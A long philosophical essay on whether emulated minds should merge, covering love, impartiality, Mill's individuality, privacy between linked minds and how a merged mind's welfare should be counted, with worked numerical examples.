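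Roger Scruton went further and held that love exists as soon as all distinction between the lovers' interests has been overcome. Albob meets this standard completely. Plato's *Symposium* contains an older version of the idea, in which the gods punish arrogant, round creatures by cutting them in half, and each half longs to rejoin the other. The story makes complete union sound like a cure only because the halves were once one creature, which Albert and Bob never were.

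Alan Soble objected in 1997 that to love people is partly to care about them for their own sake. If Bob's interests have become Albert's interests, then Albert is looking after himself when he looks after Bob, and he can neither be selfish towards Bob nor make a sacrifice for him. Suppose both men are in pain and there is only one dose of painkiller. Before the merger, Albert can give it to Bob, and Bob can know what Albert gave up. After the merger, there is only Albob to take the painkiller, so no one can give it up for someone else.

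Schmidt (2017) explains in *Are Lovers Ever One?* that Soble's objection works only against a complete union. She defends a moderate kind, which exists alongside the people in it, so each lover still has somebody else to care about. An orchestra is more than a collection of musicians, but the musicians are still there and can leave. Nozick's "we" is like this, because he said that lovers gain an additional identity and keep their own. Friedman compared a couple to a federation of states, which makes three entities, the two lovers and their union.

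Schmidt rejects complete union as a theory of love because she finds it implausible that two people could fuse into one. If engineers learned to merge minds, this reason would disappear, but Soble's objection would remain. The technology would also affect theories that treat love as a longing for a union that can never be complete. Schmidt suspects it is irrational to strive for something unattainable. If Albert and Bob could attain complete union, they would have to ask whether they had ever wanted it. She thinks most lovers want to be as close as possible without losing themselves, and she notes a feminist worry that patriarchal societies have expected this loss mostly of women.

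Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy needs two people. They reply that members of a loosely joined hivemind could keep some individuality, and that even a complete merger only takes the wish for intimacy to its logical extreme. Only the first reply is convincing. A conversation gets better as misunderstandings disappear, but two people who already had all the same thoughts would have nothing to say to each other. Albert wants to know Bob, a separate person, completely. If they merge into Albob, he will know everything Bob knew but can't be close to Bob, because Bob is no longer a separate person.

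The argument from intimacy therefore supports very deep connections between two people, but it fails at some point before a complete merger. That point may come quite early if, as many people think, intimacy also depends on having some privacy to give up.

A merger also affects people who never agreed to it. If Albert has a daughter, she loves him in particular. Albob would remember the day she was born, but he would also remember the births of Bob's children and might love them just as much. If Albert merged with a million people, she would have to share her father with perhaps a million families.

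### Is a larger self a better one?

The argument from impartiality is that merging would make people more moral. Moral behaviour requires giving others' interests their due weight, and Danaher and Petersen think people who see themselves as separate tend to favour themselves. They quote Parfit, who compared his old belief in a deep fact about his identity to living in a glass tunnel. When he gave up the belief, the walls disappeared. They also cite Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition, who trace greed, pride and jealousy to attachment to a self. Danaher and Petersen argue that if people all came to see one another as part of one hivemind, they would have achieved a perfected form of altruism. They allow that individualism also supports virtues, such as courage and charity.

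A merged mind would look impartial from the inside. If the parts of Albob that came from Bob needed repairs, he would pay for them without resentment. But he would be looking after himself rather than being generous to someone else, just as a woman who goes to the dentist in March to avoid toothache in June is looking after herself.

We can tell whether Albob has become more altruistic by how he treats Carol, who hasn't merged with anyone. Suppose that everyone in a population of 1,000 counts other people's interests for half as much as their own. Albert then keeps medicine that would do him 4 units of good and Carol 6, because he counts her 6 as 3. If he and nine others merge, they stop discounting one another. But the mind they form may still discount the other 990 people and refuse Carol the medicine for the same reason Albert did. Carol may also be worse off than before, since she now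 faces one selfish mind with the resources of ten people.

Parfit, by contrast, came to believe that the boundary between himself and others, wherever it lay, mattered less than he had thought. He didn't extend his self to include more people. His belief gives him a reason to help Carol, but he reached it without merging with anybody, and people who merged might not come to share it.

Merging could still help in a more ordinary way. If Bob was once poor, Albob remembers being hungry, and he may find it harder to ignore hungry strangers. This depends on who merges, since ten people who have always been rich would learn little about poverty from each other's memories.

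If everybody merged, no person could be unfair or generous to another, because there would be only one person. Animals and any minds created later would still be in Carol's position. If some parts of the merged mind could still suffer on their own, it might be unfair to make them suffer for the benefit of the rest.

### Does it matter who does it?

People achieve very little alone. Danaher and Petersen remark that an untrained chimpanzee would outlive an untrained human in the wild, because people depend on tools and techniques that earlier generations developed. Research has also become harder. Large international teams now do work that lone scientists once did, and some papers contain results that no single author fully understands. Danaher and Petersen conclude that people will need much greater unity of agency to keep solving their problems, possibly enough to make them a hivemind.

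But in all these examples, separate people worked together. A team doesn't need to merge its members' minds to publish a paper that none of them fully understands. The examples show that cooperation is valuable, but not that more unity is always better.

Danaher and Petersen argue that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it, in reply to the possible objection that an achievement matters only if an individual human being achieves it. This is obviously right for the patients. But some of the philosophers they draw on also think that doing something difficult, without relying on luck, makes the achiever's own life better. This second good needs someone to have it, but that could be a merged mind like Albob, since a hard theorem he proved would be his own achievement.

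However, merging may not give Albert the achievements he wanted. Suppose he has always wanted to learn the piano and Bob is a pianist. On the day they merge, Albob can play beautifully and remembers years of practice. If Albert only wanted to be able to play, he has arguably got his wish. If he wanted to learn, he hasn't, because the merge involved no learning. A merged mind might also find very little difficult. It would then need harder problems, though mathematics, at least, is unlikely to run out of them.

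Danaher and Petersen's argument from meaning draws on Baptiste Le Bihan's defence of the Buddhist doctrine of no self against the charge that it makes life pointless. Some theories hold that a life is meaningful if it is fulfilling to live, others that it must produce something valuable such as truth or beauty, and others that it must meet both conditions. None of these theories requires the fulfilment or the work to belong to a single human being, so Albob's life could be meaningful on any of them. This is a good answer to someone who thinks merged minds would have nothing to live for, but it gives Albert no reason to think his present life would mean more if he merged.

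Danaher and Petersen find such a reason in another of Nozick's ideas, that people gain meaning by going beyond their own limits and connecting with something larger. They can connect with something outside themselves or become part of a larger whole, which Nozick thought especially good for meaning. Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind would be such a whole. But a violinist in an orchestra is already part of something larger, and she remains a separate person who can reflect on that. If her mind merged completely with those of the other players, she would no longer exist to go beyond her limits. The merged mind would have limits of its own and might seek something larger to join.

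### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to live in different ways as long as they don't harm others. He called these ways of life experiments in living and gave two kinds of reason for allowing them.

One reason to value separate persons is that they correct mistakes. A custom can be bad for centuries without anyone noticing if everyone follows it. When a few people live differently, everyone else can see how it turns out. Mill made a similar point about opinions. He thought you have to hear the case against your own view from people who believe it, not only from teachers who agree with you.

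A merged mind could run some of these experiments on itself. It could let a hundred copies live differently for ten years and then reabsorb them. But it would try only the lives it already took seriously, and it would judge the results itself. The eccentrics Mill admired did not need approval from the people who thought them ridiculous. If some copies came to disagree so strongly that they refused to return, the mind would have the independent critics Mill wanted, but it would no longer be one mind.

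This part of Mill's argument is also a reason to let some people merge. Nobody knows what a merged life would be like, and a few volunteers could find out while everyone else watched. The experiment would be much less useful if everyone joined, because no separate people would be left to compare with the merged ones or to notice if something had gone wrong.

Mill also thought that individuality was part of a good life and not only a means to one. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate, while someone who chooses his own needs observation, judgment and self-control. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses and grow corn, and thought that replacing people with them would be a loss, however well they did the work. On this view, an expert who picked the perfect life for Albert would still be taking something from him, even if society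 had no mistakes left to correct.

Albob could have this good, because he could choose a life of his own. Danaher and Petersen likewise think that much of what people value about individuality could pass to the larger individual. This seems right about choosing, but the merger leaves only one person choosing how to live instead of two.

By Mill's standard, a superorganism whose operator deletes copies before they can change looks considerably worse than the merged mind Albob. The superorganism has far more separate persons, but hardly any of them chooses a way of life. Keeping people separate is therefore not enough to protect what Mill cared about.

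It is less clear whether variety is good in itself. Most people would rather have a library of ten thousand different books than ten thousand copies of the same book. A merged mind might be more like one enormous book with passages from all the different books. It would keep much of the variety, but the passages would all have to fit into one story.

### Regimes that joined no minds

Governments have told people before that the group matters more than its members. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that communist regimes, and probably some nationalist and imperial ones, pursued something like the ideal of a hivemind. These regimes sacrificed millions of people, and economies and innovation suffered. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who recommends giving up individuality.

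Danaher and Petersen reply that none of these regimes was trying to create a group mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, while nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. The regimes also forced people to take part, which Danaher and Petersen reject. Nor could the regimes have joined people's minds. A government could announce that its citizens shared one will, but they still had separate bodies and interests, an obstacle that technology might one day remove.

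This is a good reply for complete mergers. When a regime starves one village to feed another, some people suffer so that others can benefit, whereas in a fully merged mind one subject would both suffer the harm and enjoy the benefit. But the reply doesn't cover superorganisms, whose members are still separate and can each suffer, or the years in which people are only partly joined. During those years, someone has to decide what the collective wants, and whoever does so could demand sacrifices from people who are still separate enough to be hurt.

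It would also be hard to tell whether a merger had taken place. A government could connect its citizens, declare them one mind and punish anyone who complained, on the grounds that they were badly connected. The citizens might be no more united than before, but less able to say so.

Even a merged mind without internal conflict can plan badly. Merging minds helps only if the bad planning was caused by people withholding information or working against the plan.

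Danaher and Petersen partly blame the regimes' cruelty on utopian hopes, which made a few sacrifices seem tolerable. They say people can pursue a hivemind without such hopes, as one desirable future among many. But they also suggest that a hivemind might offer perfected altruism and possibly immortality. People who believed this might think many sacrifices were worth it.

### What a merged mind could keep

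Some goods need only one mind. A merged mind could enjoy music, understand physics, do difficult things and choose its own way of life. It might do most of these better than any of the people who formed it. If these were the only things that made a life good, almost the only objection to merging would be that fewer people would be living such lives.

Love, generosity and real argument all require other minds. Albob can have all of these as long as somebody else stays separate, so the first people to merge give up less than the last. A hundred separate people could form 4,950 different friendships. If they merge in groups of ten, the ten resulting minds could form only 45. If those ten merge, one mind remains and no friendships are possible. That mind could divide in two or create a companion, but it would then no longer be the only mind.

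Other goods would disappear no matter what anyone else did. Albert could no longer love Bob or give up anything for him, and neither man would have a life of his own to plan. Two strangers who merged to avoid a war might not miss much of this, but a couple who merged out of love would lose the relationship that made them want to merge.

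## Would privacy still matter?

Once Albert and Bob merge into Albob, they can no longer keep secrets from each other. Whether this is a loss depends on what the secrets were for. In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the right to privacy is only a bundle of other rights. On her view, someone who looks at the picture in your safe wrongs you because you own the picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, Thomas Scanlon replied that people have special interests in being free from certain intrusions. James Rachels, in *Why privacy is important* (1975), agreed that a theory should start from these interests, but thought there were several of them and no one simple answer to why privacy matters.

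Privacy protects people from those who have power over them. An employer who doesn't know that a worker is looking for another job can't punish her for it. Republican philosophers, who think nobody is free while at another's mercy, would add that she is less free if her employer could find out whenever he liked, even if he never did.

Privacy also lets people have different kinds of relationships. A teacher tells her husband things she wouldn't tell her doctor, and her doctor things she wouldn't tell her class. Rachels thought people need control over who knows what about them to keep such relationships distinct. Charles Fried made a similar point about friendship, which has degrees partly because people tell close friends more than they tell others.

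Some wrongs seem to involve neither power nor relationships. The dissertation *Mental Privacy* discusses a diary that may record nothing more sensitive than what its writer ate that day. Reading it without permission still seems wrong. Jeffrey Reiman's *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* (1976) offers an explanation by describing privacy as a social ritual that helps infants become persons and later shows respect for them as persons. By leaving the diary alone, other people acknowledge that the writer's thoughts are her own.

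Finally, privacy gives people room to think. Someone who is losing her faith may want to try out an argument for a week and then drop it without having to defend it to her family. Navin and Cudd note in their *Introduction* (2018) to a collection on privacy that people can find it embarrassing to reveal thoughts they haven't properly considered.

Privacy seems better defined as control over who has access to oneself than as other people's lack of access, which is how some philosophers define it. A climber who has fallen into a crevasse is out of everyone's reach, but it would be odd to say that she has privacy. If privacy is control, Albert can let Bob read his thoughts and still have privacy, provided he can shut Bob out again.

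### Separate minds that can read each other

Machines can already read a little of what people think. Zohny and Savulescu cite two systems that turned brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute, and another that used brain scans to reconstruct a story people were hearing or imagining. Anyone who could inspect a running emulation might learn far more.

Suppose Albert and Bob are still separate people with their own goals, and Albert is selling a boat. He would accept anything above 60 units, and Bob would pay up to 100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on 80. If Bob can read Albert's mind, he will offer 61. If each can read the other, Bob loses this advantage, and they may settle on 80 again after less haggling. One-sided reading is therefore a greater threat than mutual reading. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that people often conceal facts about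 themselves to mislead others. Mutual reading would prevent a good deal of fraud.

But mutual reading doesn't make people equal. An employer who reads that a worker dislikes him can dismiss her, while a worker who reads that her employer dislikes her may only feel worse. People already have unequal privacy. Westin (2003) observed in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* that the rich can withdraw from society when they wish, while people who need government support must reveal sensitive information to get it.

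The other purposes of privacy remain. If everyone can read everyone else's thoughts, the teacher's students can find out what she tells her husband. People might develop manners that forbid looking, as families in crowded houses learn to ignore what they overhear. Such manners could satisfy Reiman, because people who could read a thought and chose not to would still show respect, but they would not satisfy a republican, because the teacher would still depend on everyone's restraint.

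Of the things privacy protects, room to think would probably suffer most. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1983 that people who can't tell what others know about them may be less free to make their own plans and decisions. Someone who expects others to read every half-formed idea may stop having unusual ones, and a law against misusing what others read wouldn't bring those ideas back.

### Partly merged minds

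Zohny and Savulescu use the term "harmonized pair" for a couple who can pass each other some thoughts and feelings but still have separate identities and can choose what to share. They suggest that a more complete merger might require giving up some of this choice. If privacy is control over access, it would then shrink as the merger deepened.

Partners at this middle stage have exposed everything to each other while some of their interests still conflict, which could be dangerous. Separate minds that can read each other have the same problem, and may not care about each other at all. The middle stage ought to be safer than that, because the partners share some goals.

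They don't always do so. Suppose Albert and Bob now each value the other's gains half as much as their own, and Bob can see exactly how little Albert would accept and make a final offer. Albert would rather sell the boat for 21 units than not sell it, because his loss of 39 is slightly less than half of Bob's gain of 79. Bob prefers paying 21 to paying 61, even after counting Albert's loss, so he offers 21. Albert gets 40 units less than he would if they shared no goals. If they shared all their goals, neither would care about the price. Sharing half their goals is therefore the worst of the three stages for Albert in this example, but only because Bob sets the price.

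Connected minds may also be able to change one another. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman, Sarah, who wears electrodes that send a few simple thoughts to her partner. The couple also use mild electrical stimulation to lift each other's moods. Whenever Sarah starts to question the relationship, her partner secretly uses the stimulation to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks, and she assumes the feelings are her own. This danger therefore arises as soon as one person can alter another's brain, even if their minds have hardly merged.

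A deeper merger would make such interference harder to notice. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that members of a linked group may not know where a desire or intention came from. If thousands of people contribute to a decision, perhaps none of them will recognise it as their own. Albert might find that he is happy to sell his boat for 21 units and be unable to tell whether he changed his mind or Bob changed it for him. He would then need protection against other people changing his thoughts as well as reading them. He would also need time alone to find out what he wants.

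Access may also be unequal. Lyreskog and colleagues imagine a network of a thousand people in which only a handful receive all the data. For everyone else, joining would look much more like surveillance than merging.

The technology could also help victims. Zohny and Savulescu note that controlling behaviour is hard to prove in ordinary couples because it leaves few records. The law could require manufacturers to let users see records of how the interface is used and to warn them of unauthorised changes. But Sarah would need to be able to show those records to a therapist without her partner listening. Feminist critics of privacy, such as Catharine MacKinnon, have long argued that the privacy of the home can hide violence against women. A partly merged couple who kept outsiders away could hide abuse too, so each partner's privacy from the other matters more here than the couple's privacy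 from outsiders.

Some disputes would be more familiar. If one partner wants to talk about a shared experience and the other wants to keep it private, Zohny and Savulescu would weigh their interests as they would for two people who had been on a trip together. Their approach seems right when both partners were there. It is less convincing when Bob wants to talk about Albert's childhood, which Bob remembers only because Albert shared it.

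The danger of the middle stage depends partly on what the minds share first. Copies of one unselfish emulation already want the same things, so they have little to fear from pooling their memories. Strangers would be safer if they agreed on common goals before sharing their memories, though each would have to reveal something to show that the agreement was sincere.

### One merged mind among others

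Once Albert and Bob have fully merged, neither can use a secret against the other. Privacy between them no longer protects either from the other's power or keeps any relationship distinct, and there aren't two people left to respect each other's thoughts. Albob still needs privacy from everyone else. Zohny and Savulescu would have doctors treat a fully merged pair as one patient with the usual right to confidentiality.

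Lyreskog and colleagues consider a similar argument, that ideas such as privacy might apply to a network spanning several brains just as they do to a network inside one. They doubt this would always work, because different parts of the network might control different actions. If Albob's parts still pursued separate ends, they would need some protection from one another.

A merged mind would have a great deal to protect. Suppose any mind has a 1 per cent chance each year that a thief copies its memories. Ten separate minds would lose one mind's secrets about once every ten years. If they merged and had the same security, they would lose all ten minds' secrets about once a century. The average loss is the same, but it would come all at once, and a thief would have more reason to try. But the merged mind could also put more resources into security.

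A merged mind's neighbours might need privacy even more than it does. Carol, who hasn't merged with anyone, may have to bargain with a mind that has ten people's knowledge of her. If privacy exists partly to protect the weak, Carol's privacy deserves stronger protection than Albob's.

Albob also needs privacy to keep his friendships distinct, unless every other mind has joined him. Fried thought it made no sense to say that a man alone on a desert island enjoys complete privacy, because he has nobody to keep out. The same would be true of the only mind in existence.

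Room to think is the one purpose of privacy that might survive inside a merged mind. If Albob has several streams of thought, a strange idea in one could meet objections from all the others before it was finished. He might keep a stream apart for a few weeks, as a novelist might refuse to show anyone a first draft. He would do this to think better, since no part of him would have a right against the rest.

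A member of a superorganism has much more difficulty protecting its privacy alone. The philosophers Michele Loi and Markus Christen distinguish a group's shared secrets from what outsiders can infer about its members using their common traits. Copies of one emulation are separate minds, but they have almost everything in common. If one of them lets an inspector read its memories, the inspector also learns most of what there is to know about a thousand others, including any that refused.

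### Other people's secrets

Albert can give up his own privacy when he merges, but he also remembers what other people have told him in confidence. Sotala and Valpola think this might stop some people from merging, because they wouldn't want to betray anyone's trust. Suppose Albert's sister has told him that she is seriously ill, and Bob decides on her claims at her insurance company. If Albert and Bob merge, the mind that decides on her claims will know about her illness, even though Albert hasn't told anyone and she never agreed to share it.

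The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. By this standard, Albert wrongs his sister by merging with Bob, even if Albob never repeats what she said.

Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind is bound by contracts that its members signed before merging. If it is, Albob has to keep Albert's promise to his sister to stay silent, but Bob's contract may also require Albob to tell Bob's company about anything relevant to a claim. When two law firms merge, they can sometimes keep the lawyers for opposing clients apart. Albob can't separate Albert's knowledge from Bob's in this way, though he could refuse to handle the sister's claims.

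The problem would also affect people who never merge. Suppose somebody tells a secret to five friends, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of merging with a stranger in the next ten years. There is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will merge. People might respond by telling their friends less, or by confiding only in those who promise to stay separate. The relationships that Rachels wanted to protect would then suffer even among people who had chosen not to merge.

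Albert could ask his sister's permission, or delete the memory before merging. But if he deletes it, Albob won't know that she needs help. Copying only some memories might work better for skills than for friendships, and even skills may be hard to separate from the people involved. Sotala and Valpola expect some people to donate memories to public collections for others to learn from. If a nurse donated her memories of twenty years of work, they might include her patients.

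Before sharing a state secret, an official has to consider whether the listener might let it slip, or whether an enemy might kidnap and torture them for it. Sotala and Valpola note that such precautions would matter even more if enemies could reliably extract everything a mind knows. A confidant who merged with someone else would pass the secret to a mind that the official had never had a chance to judge.

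### Is the need for privacy universal?

Privacy might matter less to merged minds if it were only a custom of some human societies. The anthropologist Margaret Mead wrote that there was no privacy in Samoa. Alan Westin replied in the 1960s that Samoans lacked only the privacy practices familiar to his readers, and that people who live close together may find psychological ways to keep their distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the animal studies he surveyed show that the desire for privacy isn't restricted to humans.

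In *Privacy Regulation*, Altman (1977) examined ethnographic evidence from many cultures, including some that seemed to have a great deal of privacy and others very little. He also looked at family relationships, such as those between husbands and wives. He concluded that people in every culture regulate access to themselves, but by different means. One society might rely on doors and another on rules about when to look away. Scanlon similarly thought that a society could set limits on access in many ways, as long as people generally understood and observed them.

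Later work has mostly found differences in attitudes. In a survey of internet users in 38 countries, concern about privacy varied with cultural values and fell with experience of the internet. People might likewise worry less about connected minds once they were used to them. That wouldn't prove the worry was mistaken, because people sometimes stop objecting when they think objecting is useless. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe some people's attitude to online surveillance as "digital resignation".

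This evidence suggests that the need to control access is widespread, while the customs for meeting it vary much more. Altman's evidence about families suggests that people want some control even over access by those closest to them, so partly merged couples would probably want it too. But every person in these studies had their own brain and interests that could conflict with other people's, so we can't infer from the studies whether a fully merged mind would need any privacy within itself.

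### Who owns a thought?

Lawmakers wrote the main general privacy laws for people whose thoughts nobody else could read. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) forbids arbitrary interference with "privacy, family, home or correspondence", and the European Convention on Human Rights, drafted two years later, protects much the same things. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights added a separate right to the protection of personal data in 2000. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, sets detailed rules for using such data.

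Rules like these work best when each piece of information is about one identifiable human being, such as the patient in a medical record, who can decide whether to share it. The regulation can also handle a record about two people. It protects only human beings, however, so an emulation would have no rights under it. If Albert and Bob were living people with linked brains, and Bob finished a thought that Albert had begun, a court would first have to decide whose data the thought was.

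Some legal scholars have proposed treating personal data as the property of whoever produces it. Under that rule, Albert and Bob might co-own a joint thought. If either could disclose it alone, neither would have much privacy. If both had to agree, Bob could stop Albert from telling a doctor what he was thinking.

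## How should the welfare of a merged mind be counted?

If Albert and Bob can finish each other's thoughts, they may also be able to feel the same pain, and a doctor with limited time would need to know whether to count that pain once or twice. Adding up welfare is controversial even for people with separate minds. Utilitarians favour whatever produces the greatest total welfare, no matter who gets it, and their best-known critics object that this ignores the separateness of persons.

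### A loss of 10 and a gain of 15

Suppose Albert and Bob each have a welfare of 50, and a policy would lower Albert's welfare by 10 and raise Bob's by 15. The total would rise from 100 to 105, so a utilitarian supports the policy. John Rawls objected in 1971 that this treats a society as if it were one person. A student who gives up a holiday to pass an exam wrongs nobody, because the same person loses something and later gains more. Albert gets nothing in return for his loss. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

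Robert Nozick made a similar complaint in 1974. He argued that the policy uses one person for the sake of another, because society is made up only of different people and is not a larger being that gives something up for its own later good.

Rawls and Nozick still disagreed about what to do. Rawls thought inequalities should work to the advantage of the worst off, so he could accept a tax that took 10 from Albert if Bob were much poorer. Nozick thought people have rights that nobody may override for the general good, so he would have wanted Albert to agree to the tax. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces this difference to what each thought was morally important about being a person.

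If Albert and Bob have merged into Albob, neither objection applies. Albob gives up 10 to get 15 and ends up 5 better off, so making the trade is ordinary prudence. The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that utilitarians must think of mankind as a super-person, and Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, agreed that such a belief would be absurd. But the belief would be true of everyone who merged into a single mind.

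This does seem to answer the objection for losses that come after the merger, but it doesn't justify the merger itself. Suppose an official wants to take the 10 from Albert, knows he would object, and so merges him with Bob first. Nobody is left to complain about the transfer, but the official has still wronged Albert, just as a debtor who kills his creditor still hasn't paid the debt. If Albert had agreed to merge, knowing that such transfers would follow, his consent would be the main justification for them. So instead of asking whether each transfer is fair, we have to ask whether the merger was fair, which is a much larger question.

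Fairness may sometimes apply within one mind. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo (2014) argues that your day self and your night self can be separate units of moral concern, even if they share a body, a psychology and a life story. They can be in the circumstances of justice with each other, which roughly means that their interests conflict but they have to live together. For example, the night self stays out late and the day self has the headache. If Sebo is right, a merged mind with several streams of thought might owe something to a stream that did all the boring work.

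### Parfit's argument and Christie's reply

Parfit based his defense of utilitarianism on his view that a person isn't something separate from a body and a series of experiences, not on the idea of a super-person. If the unity of each life is less deep than we assumed, so is the division between lives. He argued that when we find a fact is less deep, we can plausibly give it less moral weight.

Parfit agreed that Bob's gain doesn't compensate Albert, but he distinguished compensating a loss from outweighing it. Bob's gain of 15 might matter more than Albert's loss of 10, which would make the policy right even though Albert gets nothing back. Most people accept a loss within a single life for any larger gain, but many would want the gain to be much larger when it goes to someone else. If they require twice the loss, 15 is too little. On Parfit's view they have less reason to require so much,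 and if they required only 1.4 times the loss, they would accept the policy.

The same view could also lead people to demand more fairness. If a child is only loosely connected to the adult she will become, it might be unfair to make her suffer for that adult's benefit, much as it would be unfair to make her suffer for a stranger's. Parfit accepted that principles of fairness might then apply more widely, including within single lives. But he thought they would lose so much weight everywhere that utilitarians would gain on balance. He said that his view made this conclusion more plausible but didn't logically entail it.

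If he was right, merging makes little difference to the policy, because the boundary it removes was never very important. Merging makes the most difference to someone who, like Rawls, thinks the boundary matters a great deal.

The philosopher Tim Christie replied in 2009 that a fact can be shallow and still deserve great weight. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), he pointed to three natural facts behind our habit of treating people as separate. Each human has a particular history, each is a separate organism, and most can plan for their own future. In his earlier thesis, *Persons and partiality*, Christie conjectured that this separateness gives a rationale for restrictions on killing or badly hurting innocent people, even when doing so would produce the best outcome.

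Christie supported his reply by imagining two other species. In the first, the "mergers", any two unattached members who come close fuse at the hand and stay fused for several years. If somebody cuts the joined hand, both feel it, but each keeps their own desires and plans. A merger could hardly promise anything without their partner's agreement, and a court couldn't imprison one without imprisoning the other. Members of the second species share a mind, so they all feel one member's pain, and they are all delighted when one wins the lottery. Their individual bodies would matter about as much as cells do. Christie thought both species would need a very different morality from ours, and took this as evidence that our separateness is morally important.

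John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, isn't sure this test is sound. Parfit could answer that the facts that matter morally are the same for every possible species. If so, the need for a different morality would count against the moral importance of separateness.

Christie's three facts could also all fail to hold for digital minds. Albert and Bob are emulations, so they aren't organisms. They could exchange their histories, and after merging they would have one future to plan for. Danaher and Petersen point out that Christie's argument depends on the limits of present technology, which Christie accepts. This restricts his conclusion more than it refutes it. The argument still gives Albob a reason to treat Carol fairly, because she hasn't merged with anyone and has her own history and future, but it gives him no reason to be fair to the part of himself that used to be Albert.

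### Twenty or fourteen?

Christie's two mergers feel a single pain in their joined hand. Suppose Albert and Bob have linked only part of their minds in a similar way. Each has private experiences worth 4, and they share one experience worth 6. If we count by subject, each man has 10, so the total is 20. If we count by experience, we count the shared one only once, so the total is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14.

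For n minds that each have private welfare p and share an experience worth s, the two totals are

n(p + s) and np + s.

With a thousand minds and the same values, counting by subject gives 10,000 and counting by experience gives 4,006.

Some people would say that two minds can't share an experience, because every experience belongs to exactly one subject. On one reading of integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, Albert and Bob would become a single mind as soon as they were connected enough to share any experience, so there would be no overlap to count.

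If overlap is possible, counting by experience can seem unfair. Suppose a doctor can treat either a linked pair who share a pain of 6 or two unconnected people who each have a pain of 4. If we count by experience, the doctor should treat the unconnected people, because their pains total 8 and the shared pain counts only once, as 6. Yet each member of the linked pair is in more pain than either unconnected person.

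Counting by subject has a different problem. Albert's brain would still be conscious if it lost any one of its cells, and some philosophers conclude that his head contains a huge number of overlapping conscious systems, all having the same experiences. A larger person would contain more of these systems, so counting each one as a subject would wrongly imply that hitting a large man's thumb with a hammer is worse than hitting a small man's.

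In 2024, Sebo and the philosopher Luke Roelofs proposed a way to reconcile these reactions. They count by experience, but hold that much of an experience's value comes from what it contributes to the rest of a mind. If the conjoined Hogan twins share tastes, the taste of ketchup is part of something pleasant for the twin who likes it and something unpleasant for the other. Similarly, a shared pain might frighten Albert and ruin Bob's plans for the evening, and those effects are private.

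Suppose only 1 of the 6 units belongs to the shared experience itself, and each man gets the other 5 from his own reaction to it. Counting by experience now gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, almost the same as counting by subject. If the same is true of the doctor's patients, the linked pair have 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 units of pain, so they come first after all.

As the merger deepens, the reactions become shared too. In the table, each man starts with a welfare of 10, and they share more and more of it.

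| Shared welfare, out of 10 each | Total by subject | Total by experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 9.9 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 10, with one subject left | 10 | 10 |

When two minds merge gradually, counting welfare by subject halves the total at the last step, even though almost nothing about the minds changes then. The total declines smoothly if we count by experience instead, which is a good reason to prefer that method in these cases.

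Counting by experience also has an odd result. Suppose two patients each need an agonising procedure, and a surgeon could fuse their minds while it lasted so that there was only one stream of pain. If we count by experience, the fusion would halve the suffering, even though each patient would go through as much as he would have alone. The patients would also share their reactions to the pain, so private reactions can't make up the difference. Roelofs and Sebo leave this kind of case unresolved. The philosopher Javier-Castellanos has objected to counting by experience on the grounds that pain is bad only because it is bad for those who feel it, and this objection is most convincing in cases like this one.

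### Two copies of one headache

Duplicating an experience is different from sharing one. Suppose an operator runs two copies of Albert on separate machines and gives them the same input, so that for an hour they have exactly the same headache. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that there are two headaches. On the rival view, a headache is simply a certain way of feeling, so running it twice doesn't produce a second headache, just as printing a novel twice doesn't produce a second novel.

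If the universe is so large that every possible human experience happens somewhere, the rival view has the alarming implication that hurting someone adds no suffering to the universe, since that suffering would exist anyway. The rival view also makes a great deal depend on tiny differences. If one copy of Albert hears a door slam and the other doesn't, then on that view there are two experiences where there was one. Bostrom's view seems more plausible for both reasons.

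Bostrom's view also makes merging copies more significant. If the operator replaced the two matching copies with one, she would halve the amount of headache on his view and change nothing on the rival view. A company that ran a million identical copies of a contented worker would produce a million times as much contentment as one worker has on Bostrom's view, but only the same amount on the rival view. In practice the copies would soon have different experiences, and both views would then count nearly all the copies.

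The number of experiences or persons in a merged mind might not be a whole number. Bostrom argued that some computers, such as those with unreliable parts, could produce a fraction of an experience. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson argued in 2023 that persons might not come in whole numbers either. Halfway through the merger, there may be no correct answer to whether Albert and Bob are one person or two. A utilitarian who counts by experience can cope with this, but it is much harder for anyone who wants to give each person a fair share, because they have to know how many persons there are.

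### One vast mind or a hundred small ones

Suppose a hundred small minds each have 10 units of resources and get 10 units of welfare from them, for a total welfare of 1,000. They then merge and pool their resources. If the merged mind gets as much welfare from each unit of resources as they did, the total stays the same. If each extra unit benefits it less than the one before, as is usually true of money for people, the total might fall to 300. But the merged mind might also have pleasures that no small mind could have, and the total might rise to 3,000.

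In 2021, Shulman and Bostrom described minds of this last kind as "super-beneficiaries", which would get far more welfare from resources than people do. Suppose Carol also has 10 units and gets a welfare of 10 from them, while the vast mind would get 30 from the same units. Somebody who cared only about total welfare would give all of Carol's units to the vast mind. Nozick had used an imaginary "utility monster" to make this objection to utilitarianism, and merging might create a real one. The hundred minds would no longer have to make sacrifices for one another, but their merger might require a very large sacrifice from Carol, who never joined them.

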